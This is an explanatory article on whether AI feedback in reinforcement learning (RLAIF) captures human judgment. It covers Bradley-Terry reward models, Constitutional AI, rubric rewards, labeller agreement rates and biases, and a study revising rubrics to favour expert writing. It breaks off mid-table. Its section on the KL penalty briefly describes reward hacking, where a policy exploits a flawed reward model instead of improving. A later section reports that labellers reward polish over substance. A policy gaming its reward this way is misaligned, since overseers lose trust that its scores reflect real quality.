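# Can AI feedback in reinforcement learning capture the full range of human judgment?

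## How AI feedback is used in training, and what it stands in for

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method of training language models in which an AI model judges the responses of the model being trained. It derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging. In both methods, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. Each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The AI model that judges responses is the AI labeller, which many papers call an LLM judge.

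Developers train language models on judgments of their answers because the earlier stages of training leave a gap. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, and developers then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers. These examples teach format well but do less for tone, politeness or creativity, which are hard to capture in a single correct response, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, and developers now train on such checks as well, but no such check exists for a joke.

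### Human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Most later accounts of the method follow the pattern of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022.

Training on feedback begins with a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human choices, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, so we can't tell from the label whether the person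 cared about accuracy, caution or length.

Developers then train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that produces words, and put in its place one that produces a number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

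Two properties of this formula matter for subjective judgments. First, it depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A reward model fitted to pairs can therefore learn which of two jokes is funnier, but not whether either is funny. Second, the formula assumes each response has a single underlying score. The best-fitting gap is about 0.85 both when 70% of people prefer A and when everyone is mildly undecided and chooses A seven times in ten, so the gap doesn't distinguish disagreement from indecision.

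In the last step the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving, which is usually called reward hacking.

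The weight τ on the penalty for departing from the starting model also affects how often the trained model gives responses that only a minority prefers. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward. Suppose the starting model finds two responses equally likely, and 70% of people prefer the first while 30% prefer the second. With τ at 1, the trained policy produces them in the same 70 to 30 proportion. With τ at 0.1, the odds become nearly 4,800 to 1, so the second response almost disappears, even if people supplied every label.

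### Where the AI labeller comes in

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that even in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward during training comes from an AI model and not from immediate human oversight. People supply only the labels used to train that model, typically tens of thousands of them. With AI feedback, a model produces the labels too.

A paper from the company Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The procedure has two stages, both guided by a constitution, a written list of general principles. In the first stage, a model that people had trained only to be helpful received prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using principles drawn at random. Anthropic then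 fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites.

The second stage produced the preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate language model, the labeller, was then given the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one of sixteen principles. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The label was the probability the labeller assigned to each letter, so it could record a close call. When the labeller reasoned step by step before answering, however, its probabilities were near 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore forced the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. The labels still showed which response the labeller preferred, but very little about how strongly it preferred it.

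The original experiment in AI feedback replaced human judgments about harm but kept the other human judgments used in training. The reward model learned from a mix of AI labels on harm and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Human judgment also shaped the principles and, in the version with step-by-step reasoning, the labeller, which had been trained with human feedback on helpfulness.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, went further and used only AI labels, for summaries as well as for helpful and harmless dialogue. The researchers gave a model a text and two candidate responses, and took the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates affected the model's choice, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A label might be 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other.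 These numbers measure one model's uncertainty and need not match the shares of people who would prefer each summary, though both are written as proportions.

The same paper introduced direct scoring, which drops the reward model. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new responses resemble those less and less as training changes it. In direct scoring, the labeller grades each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability that the labeller gives to each. If the labeller gives a 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1, which Lee and colleagues then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. Unlike a comparison, grades can show that two jokes are both bad.

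A labeller can also score against a rubric, a written list of specific criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, separate the two kinds of list by when they take shape: a constitution states what matters before anyone has seen a prompt, while a rubric in the narrow sense fits one prompt. Their general formula for the reward is a weighted sum,

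reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where each s is the labeller's score on one criterion and each w its weight. The simplest version, in *RubricArmor* (2026), asks for a pass or a fail on each criterion and takes the share of passes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that write research reports, has the labeller score every criterion from 0 to 4 and takes a mean weighted by importance. That mean makes up half of the total reward; format, citations and the use of search supply the other half.

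A rubric can fix how much dullness lowers the reward, but the labeller still has to decide what is dull. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts. Three of the criteria in the shortened list are hard rules: exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, each with a brief account of its significance. The other two are softer, and one of them asks for "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". Under *RubricArmor*'s equal weighting, an answer that fails only that criterion, because it is dull, scores 0.8 and so loses a fifth of the reward.

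### How widely developers use each method

After some early debate about whether it worked, AI feedback "became the default", Lambert writes, and cost was one obvious reason. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and an AI label at under one cent. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. If that is right, the price comparison overstates the advantage of AI labels, because buying more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

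The leading companies still use preference labels from people and, according to Lambert, treat them as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, gives the values in Claude's constitution as the aim of post-training, the work that follows the initial learning from text, and lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid crowd workers. The publisher Manning, in its summary of the textbook's chapter on the subject, describes a common division of labour in which people take the hard or sensitive cases and AI supplies feedback in bulk. Lambert notes that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI feedback across all domains, so there are no reliable figures for the share of each variant.

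*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) explains that current post-training runs through many rounds in which either a reward model or an AI labeller scores new responses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a separate expert for each field, using reward models suited to that field's criteria for success, and then merging the experts into one model. Rubrics are the newest addition. Lambert dates their rise to late 2024 and 2025, as a way to extend the success of checkable rewards to tasks without clear answers. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, 17 are dated 2025 or 2026.

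This matters more now because the stage of training that uses these scores has grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Lambert reproduces, puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026. These figures include training on checkable answers, so they overstate the share of computing spent on training that depends on judgment.

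### What the human label was for

Whether an AI labeller is an adequate substitute for a human annotator depends on the human's role, which developers rarely specify. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

An annotator may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The right answer is then whatever the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule the annotator freely. OpenAI used annotators this way for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

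An annotator may instead supply evidence about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people here find this offensive?). Designers who disagree with good evidence have a reason to change their minds. Coyne's example is Anthropic's earlier work on human feedback, which let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter the workers by agreement.

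Annotators may instead have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A representative group can settle the question because of who its members are, much as a legislature can, without claiming to have found a correct answer. Coyne argues that the annotators must be selected randomly or representatively, and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. Jury learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues, comes close to this because it requires the practitioner to choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

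How to treat disagreement among annotators depends on their role. If they extend the designers' judgment, a split vote is noise, and taking the majority removes it. If they are evidence of a community's taste, the split is information about that taste, and a majority label discards it. If they have authority to decide, choosing a rule for combining their votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule is the usual starting point.

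An AI labeller fits the extending role most easily, because designers write down what they want and the model applies it at scale. Coyne finds a mixture of roles in Constitutional AI. The principles extend the designers' preferences, but the labeller interprets them using what it learned from human text, which is a kind of evidence. Coyne adds that the method has no annotators, which is true for the harm labels, but people provided the helpfulness labels. As for authority, an AI labeller does not belong to any public, and it is doubtful that it can represent one.

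For matters of taste, what AI feedback loses depends largely on which role applies. Coyne assigns style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, mainly to the designers, because the product is theirs. On that view, an AI labeller that judged tone exactly as its developer would loses nothing that human feedback was meant to supply. That seems too simple for prose or humour, where the developer presumably wants readers to enjoy the result and is poorly placed to know whether they do. Coyne allows that annotators may know customers' preferences better than designers do, in which case their labels serve as evidence of those preferences.

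### Four meanings of "capturing" human judgment

Suppose a hundred people read two jokes, and 60 prefer the pun while 40 prefer the deadpan one. An AI labeller could capture their judgment by choosing the pun, as the majority did. The usual measure of this is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. Lee and colleagues compute it by converting the AI's soft label of, say, 0.6 to 0.4 into a vote for the first response, then checking whether the human chose that response too.

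A labeller could also reproduce the preference distribution, choosing the pun 60% of the time and the deadpan joke 40%, but it would then have a lower agreement rate than a labeller that always picks the pun. The labeller that always picks the pun agrees with a person drawn at random from the hundred 60% of the time. The one that reproduces the distribution agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

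Predicting what one person will prefer is another task, and it requires information about that person. Neither of those labellers can tell you which joke a particular friend would like, because even a perfect account of the group gives only the odds that the friend will like each one.

The last meaning is that people prefer the trained policy's writing to the alternative, which is a test of the policy rather than the labels. Lee and colleagues measured this separately, as a win rate. Human evaluators preferred policies trained on AI labels to policies trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue, and neither result was distinguishable from an even split. The models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a policy's success can depend only loosely on the size of its labeller. Evaluators preferred the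 trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time when the labeller was much larger than the policy, and 68% of the time when the labeller was no larger.

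## How often an AI labeller chooses what people choose

A labeller that chose at random would agree with people 50% of the time. The upper benchmark is below 100%, because people often disagree with each other about the same pair of responses.

### How often people agree with each other

How often people agree with each other is a useful reference point for how often an AI labeller agrees with them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who labelled none of that data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

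These rates depend heavily on which pairs are compared. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labellers agreed with the researchers between about 65% and about 85% of the time. The low figure came from the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same trained policy. Labellers face comparisons like these throughout reinforcement learning.

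An AI labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging better than a person. Suppose every pair of responses splits people about 84 to 16. Two people picked at random would agree about 73% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, but a labeller that always chose the majority's response would agree with a single person 84% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree about 73% of the time, but no labeller can do better than that. The highest possible score against individual labels therefore lies between 73% and 84%, and we can't tell where from the average alone.

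The score also depends on whether the target is one person's choice or a group's. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI labeller that compared written arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is a steadier target than an individual. A fairer test in the same paper leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the labeller with everyone else. The labeller did at least as well as that person 84.1% of the time.

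The fairer test can also reverse the result. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three sets of human ratings of software texts. For one of them, nine students had rated how readable each piece of code was. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The AI labeller Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the students' median rating, and the students scored 0.23 against each other, so the labeller appeared to outdo them. When He and colleagues scored each student against the median of the other eight, the students reached 0.40. (The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant.)

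An AI labeller can also seem to match human judgment better than people do when the test items are selected because people dispute them. On contested summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo matched the pooled rating for content far better than people matched each other. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the labeller's place, the human had a similar advantage. People often dispute matters of taste, so a claim that an AI labeller outdoes people on them needs this check.

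### How recent labellers compare

On open-ended comparisons, recent labellers often agree with people about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. *DSArena* (2026) tested three labellers on 500 votes in which people chose between AI agents that analyse data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with 67.2% of the votes, MiMo V2.6 Pro with 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna with 66.2%. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured agreement with the majority of three experts. GPT-5-Thinking reached 75.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached only 50.0%.

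These rates look similar to older ones. In *HREF* (2024), the best GPT-4 Turbo setup agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a person. The tasks differ too much for this to show that labellers have stopped improving, but a much more capable model does not necessarily agree with people much more often.

AI labellers match people more closely when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a response violated a specific written criterion. The AI labeller agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people with each other. Similarly, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) placed 27 of 54 labellers in its top tier on items where people agreed closely. Human agreement on those items was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where, as with alpha, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

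He and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The three models scored 0.17 to 0.19 on code readability, against the students' 0.40. Even on summaries whose content three people had rated identically, the models' agreement with the human rating was only 0.52 to 0.68. Some of this shortfall may come from stricter marking. A labeller that ranked every item as people do but marked everything one point lower would get a lower alpha, yet it would make the same choice as people between any two responses.

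### What the early training experiments found

The early evidence that AI labels are good enough for training came from a comparison with human feedback that Lee and colleagues first released in 2023. For each of three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), they trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then used each to train a policy from the same small starting model.

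The policy trained on AI feedback beat the starting model on 71% of summaries, and the policy trained on human feedback beat it on 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On the harmless task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model. Some of the gain in summaries came from length, since both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. After correcting statistically for length, the summary win rates fell to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback.

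The two policies did equally well, even though the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels. On summaries not used in training, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.3% for the other model. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 67.8% compared with 76.0%.

In the best-known result from Lee and colleagues, the AI labeller matched people's choices on 78.0% of summary pairs. This is slightly above the 73% to 77% they cite for agreement between people, but they had kept only the pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. On the dialogue tasks, where they applied no such filter, the best rates were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

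The three tasks reveal little about taste. A reader can check a summary against the post for missing or invented facts, and the labeller was told to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage. The helpfulness labels recorded which response was more informative and honest, and the harmlessness evaluation required a yes or no. An AI labeller could do all of this well and still be unable to tell which of two accurate summaries is more enjoyable to read. Lee and colleagues noticed that the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote less fluent summaries, with run-on sentences, while the human-feedback policy sometimes invented details, but a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference.

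Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned how much of the gain from AI feedback comes from the feedback itself. Developers at the time commonly fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. When Sharma and colleagues reproduced this recipe, the feedback stage often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's answers, without any feedback, worked as well or better for every model they tried. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that fine-tuning improved the models little or not at all.

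Their explanation is that a labeller can only choose among the responses it receives. They simulated a task with 100 possible responses, in which a weak model's answers centred on about the 40th percentile of quality and a strong model's on about the 80th. Rewarding the better of two of its own answers improved the weak model, but copying the strong model improved it more, because the weak model rarely produced an excellent answer for the labeller to reward.

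So a policy can improve under AI feedback by picking up some of a stronger model's ability, in which case the improvement is poor evidence that the labels captured human judgment. But Sharma and colleagues measured win rates with the same AI labeller that had supplied the feedback, so their results don't show what people would have preferred. They also caution against extending the conclusion to human feedback, since people find it much harder to write an excellent answer than to recognise one. And in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model that the policy started from. People still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, and a stronger labeller can't explain that result.

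### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

If human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, as the rule of thumb goes, two labellers with the same agreement rate can affect training very differently. Suppose each makes the wrong choice on 250 of 1,000 pairs, one at random and the other whenever the worse response is longer. The random mistakes largely cancel out, but the other labeller's mistakes train the reward model to favour longer responses.

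Different people make at least partly different errors, so a majority vote can remove some of them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the three had erred independently, and equally often on every pair of summaries, agreement would have risen to about 81%, so people evidently also share some errors or find some of the same pairs hard.

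There is stronger evidence that AI labellers are consistent with themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (*JudgeProfile*, 2026) had 21 labellers compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and specificity. They then estimated how much weight each labeller gave to each quality. Each labeller's weights from one half of the data closely matched those from the other half, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between different labellers was only 0.61.

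Labellers often saw the same things in a response and still chose differently. On one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 labellers in the comparison called the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer called the first more insightful. Overall, they split 8 to 11. This looks like a difference in priorities, and a stable one. Cao and colleagues could correct part of it with a fixed set of new weights for each dataset, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. No fixed correction could have removed random errors. (The reference labels came from people, other AI models and benchmarks, so the first figure is not purely a rate of agreement with people.)

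*DSArena* shows three AI labellers differing from people in the same direction. People chose the analysis that had produced more files 64.9% of the time, while the labellers did so 71.7% of the time on average. People had a stronger preference for fast answers and clear visual presentation. Adding more labellers of this kind would not restore the preference for clear charts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in AI responses, found that a vote among eight AI labellers still predicted human choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

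AI labellers also make some random errors. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two labellers on identical comparisons with the randomness setting at zero, and both changed some of their verdicts.

### Position, length and a labeller's own style

Position bias is the easiest repeated error to detect, because a researcher can swap the two responses and ask the labeller again. Lee and colleagues' largest labeller chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, usually the first. Their smallest labeller did so on 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second.

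Recent models still vary widely in how much the order of the options affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three labellers on comparisons of summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries revealed 142 biased or inconsistent verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 from Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second both times, and it chose the one shown first both times in only one case.

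Some published rates overstate how often a labeller's choice depends on the order of the two responses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which the labeller did not open its reply with a verdict. Swapping the order changed the choice 89.7% of the time when they forced a choice from the probabilities of the first word, but 47.5% of the time when they let the labeller finish its reply.

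Averaging the labels from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels a fixed preference for one position. But if the labeller picks whichever response comes second both times with equal confidence, the averaged label is 50–50 and the reward model learns nothing from the pair about which response is better. Labellers seem to flip on pairs where they have little besides position to go on. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four labellers matched a benchmark's reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed.

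A preference for longer answers is harder to classify as an error, because longer answers may be more useful and people favour them too, judging by the corrected win rates in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tended to be the longer one in a dataset called Nectar and the shorter one in another, PPE Best-of-K. A labeller that consistently favoured longer answers would therefore look well aligned on the first dataset and badly aligned on the second.

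A labeller may also favour text that resembles its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. In nine of twelve pairings within the Qwen family, one model favoured the other.

Self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate self-preference from quality, some by using tasks with checkable answers and others by adjusting for quality. Prose and humour have no answer to check, and any adjustment for quality depends on somebody's taste. During training, both responses usually come from the policy, so the labeller isn't choosing between its own response and another model's. Self-preference would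 then favour whichever response sounds more like the labeller.

### Agreement about models and agreement about responses

AI labellers can agree with one another almost perfectly about which models write best, but much less about which responses are best. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks, from fiction to finance. They repeated this at eleven randomness settings, for 105,600 evaluations in all. The labellers' rankings of the models by average score correlated at 0.99, but the correlation on individual responses was 0.72.

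Averaging accounts for the difference. The 32 models' average scores ranged from near 1 out of 10 for raw models to 7.8, and a labeller's odd verdicts mostly cancel out over 100 tasks. This helps when ranking models, but it doesn't help reinforcement learning in the same way, because reinforcement learning rewards responses one at a time and often has to separate two that are about equally good.

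Song and colleagues also found that agreement was lower on better writing. The correlation averaged 0.81 for raw models and 0.76 for models trained to reason before answering, and it was only 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the model with the highest scores. They argue that labellers can easily spot bad writing from its surface features, but rely on polish and a confident tone when all the responses are competent. That may be right, but some of the pattern could arise because a correlation tends to fall when scores bunch together near the top, even if the labellers judge just as carefully. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the model with the lowest scores, which had a correlation of only 0.60.

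An example from Song and colleagues supports the argument about polish. The task was to write a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China, and the response forecast rapid growth from after-school lessons. Claude gave it 9.3 and Gemini 9.9, with praise for its professional tone and formatting. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the labellers had to write down relevant knowledge and their own criteria before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

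That procedure generally lowered agreement between labellers, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the original consensus was shallow. However, agreement rose for education and academic writing and fell only slightly for literature. Part of the overall fall must also come from each labeller writing its own criteria. In a separate test on two models' writing, labellers with independent criteria correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised this to about 0.62. Much of the agreement between AI labellers may therefore come from the shared scoring form.

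Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't say which labeller's choices were closest to readers'. But when two labellers choose different responses from a pair, at least one must disagree with most people.

*ComplexIF* (2026) found the same gap on a more objective task, following detailed instructions. Three labellers ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but they agreed less on single criteria. They gave the same verdict more than nine times in ten, but because about 90% of the criteria passed, two labellers would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

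People may not share AI labellers' consensus about which models are best. In *DSArena*, AI verdicts and human votes on the same 500 comparisons produced rankings of data-analysis agents that correlated only weakly to moderately.

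## Putting judgment into written criteria

Developers steer an AI labeller mainly with text, such as a question, a principle or a rubric. Any part of a standard that the text leaves out has to come from what the labeller learned in training. So it matters how much of a judgment people can write down.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a well-known reason to doubt that written criteria can capture all of human judgment. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, but they usually can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An editor who cuts the last line of a poem may be relying on it. The editor is sure that the line spoils the ending, but couldn't state a rule for finding the lines to cut in other poems.

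People also leave things unsaid that they could easily say. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for the elderly. The request doesn't mention rest breaks or accessible routes, but anyone writing criteria for a good answer would soon think of both. Tacit knowledge is harder to write down, because an expert who thinks hard about a quality may still have only a word for it, such as "graceful".

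One reply is that a labeller doesn't need a definition of "graceful". Its pretraining data included the word in many reviews of prose, dance and architecture, so it may have learned to apply the word roughly as people do, and most people learned it without a definition too. Anthropic relied on something like this in Constitutional AI when it asked for the response that a "wise" person would give. If the reply is right, a rubric only has to name a quality for the labeller to look for it. But a labeller could use the word correctly in conversation and still misjudge which sentences are graceful, so the reply needs testing.

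### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose the prompt asks for a wedding toast from the bride's sister, and each response earns the weights of the criteria it passes.

| Criterion | Weight | Toast A | Toast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells how the couple met | 0.25 | pass | fail |
| Includes a funny story | 0.25 | pass | pass |
| Thanks the parents | 0.15 | pass | fail |
| Wishes the couple well | 0.15 | pass | pass |
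| Holds the guests' attention | 0.20 | fail | pass |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.60** |

Toast A includes everything expected and bores the guests. Toast B tells one story very well, and leaves out the thanks and the first meeting because they would have slowed it down. The labeller marks every item correctly, including the last, and Toast A still scores higher. Many training algorithms compare each response's reward with the average reward for responses to the same prompt, so the policy would learn to write more toasts like A.

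Toast B would win if the weight on holding attention rose above one third and the other weights shrank in proportion. But then much of the reward would depend on the vaguest item in the list, and the list was meant to replace a vague overall impression. The underlying problem is that adding up scores gives thanking the parents the same value in every toast, even though it improves one toast and spoils another. Someone could write a criterion for that exception, but they would have to think of it first.

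Another option is to show the labeller the whole rubric and ask for a single grade, which lets it weigh the criteria case by case. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, tested both this and adding up the scores. Scale AI reports that the single-grade version did best on a set of medical questions from HealthBench, scoring 0.3194, compared with 0.2489 for training on a numerical grade with no rubric. But HealthBench also scores answers against criteria, written by physicians, so it penalises an answer for covering too much only if a physician included a criterion for that.

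### When labellers prefer AI text to the experts' own

Researchers at Meta tested whether AI labellers recognise expert writing. They first described the work in a September 2026 post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI* ("slop" is a common name for fluent but poor AI-generated text). Li, Jin and colleagues published the full account a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

In one experiment, researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a computer-science paper, had a model write a replacement, and had a labeller compare it with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 did both jobs, and each labeller saw every pair in both orders. When the labellers had no rubric and were told only to judge the writing as a whole, they preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer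 and labeller. When they scored both versions against a rubric that a model had generated for that section, the AI version won every comparison.

Length doesn't explain this, because the writers had to stay within about 15% of the original's word count. Without that limit, models often wrote two or three times as much and tended to score higher for it. The problem was that the generated rubrics were checklists of the paper's contents, because the instructions for writing them asked for the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey. A model that squeezed the whole paper into its introduction scored well, while the human author, much like Toast B, lost marks for deliberately leaving details out.

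The result without a rubric is a problem for the reply to Polanyi. The labellers were free to use whatever they had learned about good academic prose, and they usually preferred the replacement to the published text. However, Li and colleagues assumed that the original was better and didn't ask independent readers to compare the two. They also chose the papers by having Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, rate the quality of their writing, so which papers counted as expert depended on an AI's score. Some of the replacements may have been improvements, but it is harder to believe that all of them were, which is what the generated rubrics implied.

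### Rewriting the rubrics until the experts won

Li and colleagues changed the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics and used experts' text to test each change, without asking the experts to explain their standards.

They began with 13 papers, using eight to revise the instructions and five to check the results. In each round, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote a rubric for every missing section, wrote its own version of the section, and scored both that version and the expert's. Another model, Kimi K2.6, received the scores, the pairs where the expert lost by the most, and the labeller's one-line reasons. It then rewrote the instructions to favour the experts "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". Kimi did not receive the sections themselves, and a length limit forced it to merge criteria instead of adding more.

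The experts' versions overtook the AI versions in the fourth of seven rounds. On the five papers kept for checking, the experts' versions rose from an average score of 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the AI versions fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The most successful instructions include the principle "Omission Is a Virtue". They give the largest weight, 35% to 40%, to staying within the section's proper scope, and a single minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score on that criterion to 5. For example, a related-work section must not mention the authors' own method, and an abstract may mention broad gains but not exact results.

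So at least part of the experts' sense of what to leave out can be written down, even if no expert could have dictated it. A comparison of good and bad examples was enough to find it. (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, from 2025, did without written criteria and trained a reward model on edits to prose. Experienced writers preferred *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025)'s selections 66% of the time.)

But the rules that Kimi wrote are cruder than the judgment they stand in for. Many good abstracts give an exact figure, and the experts' own sections earned only half marks. The revised rubrics also lowered the AI text's score by 4.9 points but raised the experts' score by only 1.6. They may therefore describe one common fault in AI writing better than they describe what makes a section good.

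### What training on the revised rubrics changed

Li and colleagues then used the revised rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, with a much larger Qwen model as the labeller. For papers, they added a second round, in which they revised the instructions again to find what still separated the experts from the trained policy, and trained on both sets of rubrics. They kept a third set for testing.

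They used the same approach for two other kinds of writing, with one round of training each. For stories, the policy read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. They developed the rubrics using novels by winners of the Nobel Prize or early winners of the Pulitzer Prize. For Wikipedia, the policy wrote a section of an article that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. These prizes and editors' ratings are better evidence of quality than an AI rating because they come from outside the experiment.

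GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, on a scale where the human text gets 10. Of the three sets of rubrics, the one for papers has the lowest score.

| Kind of writing | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
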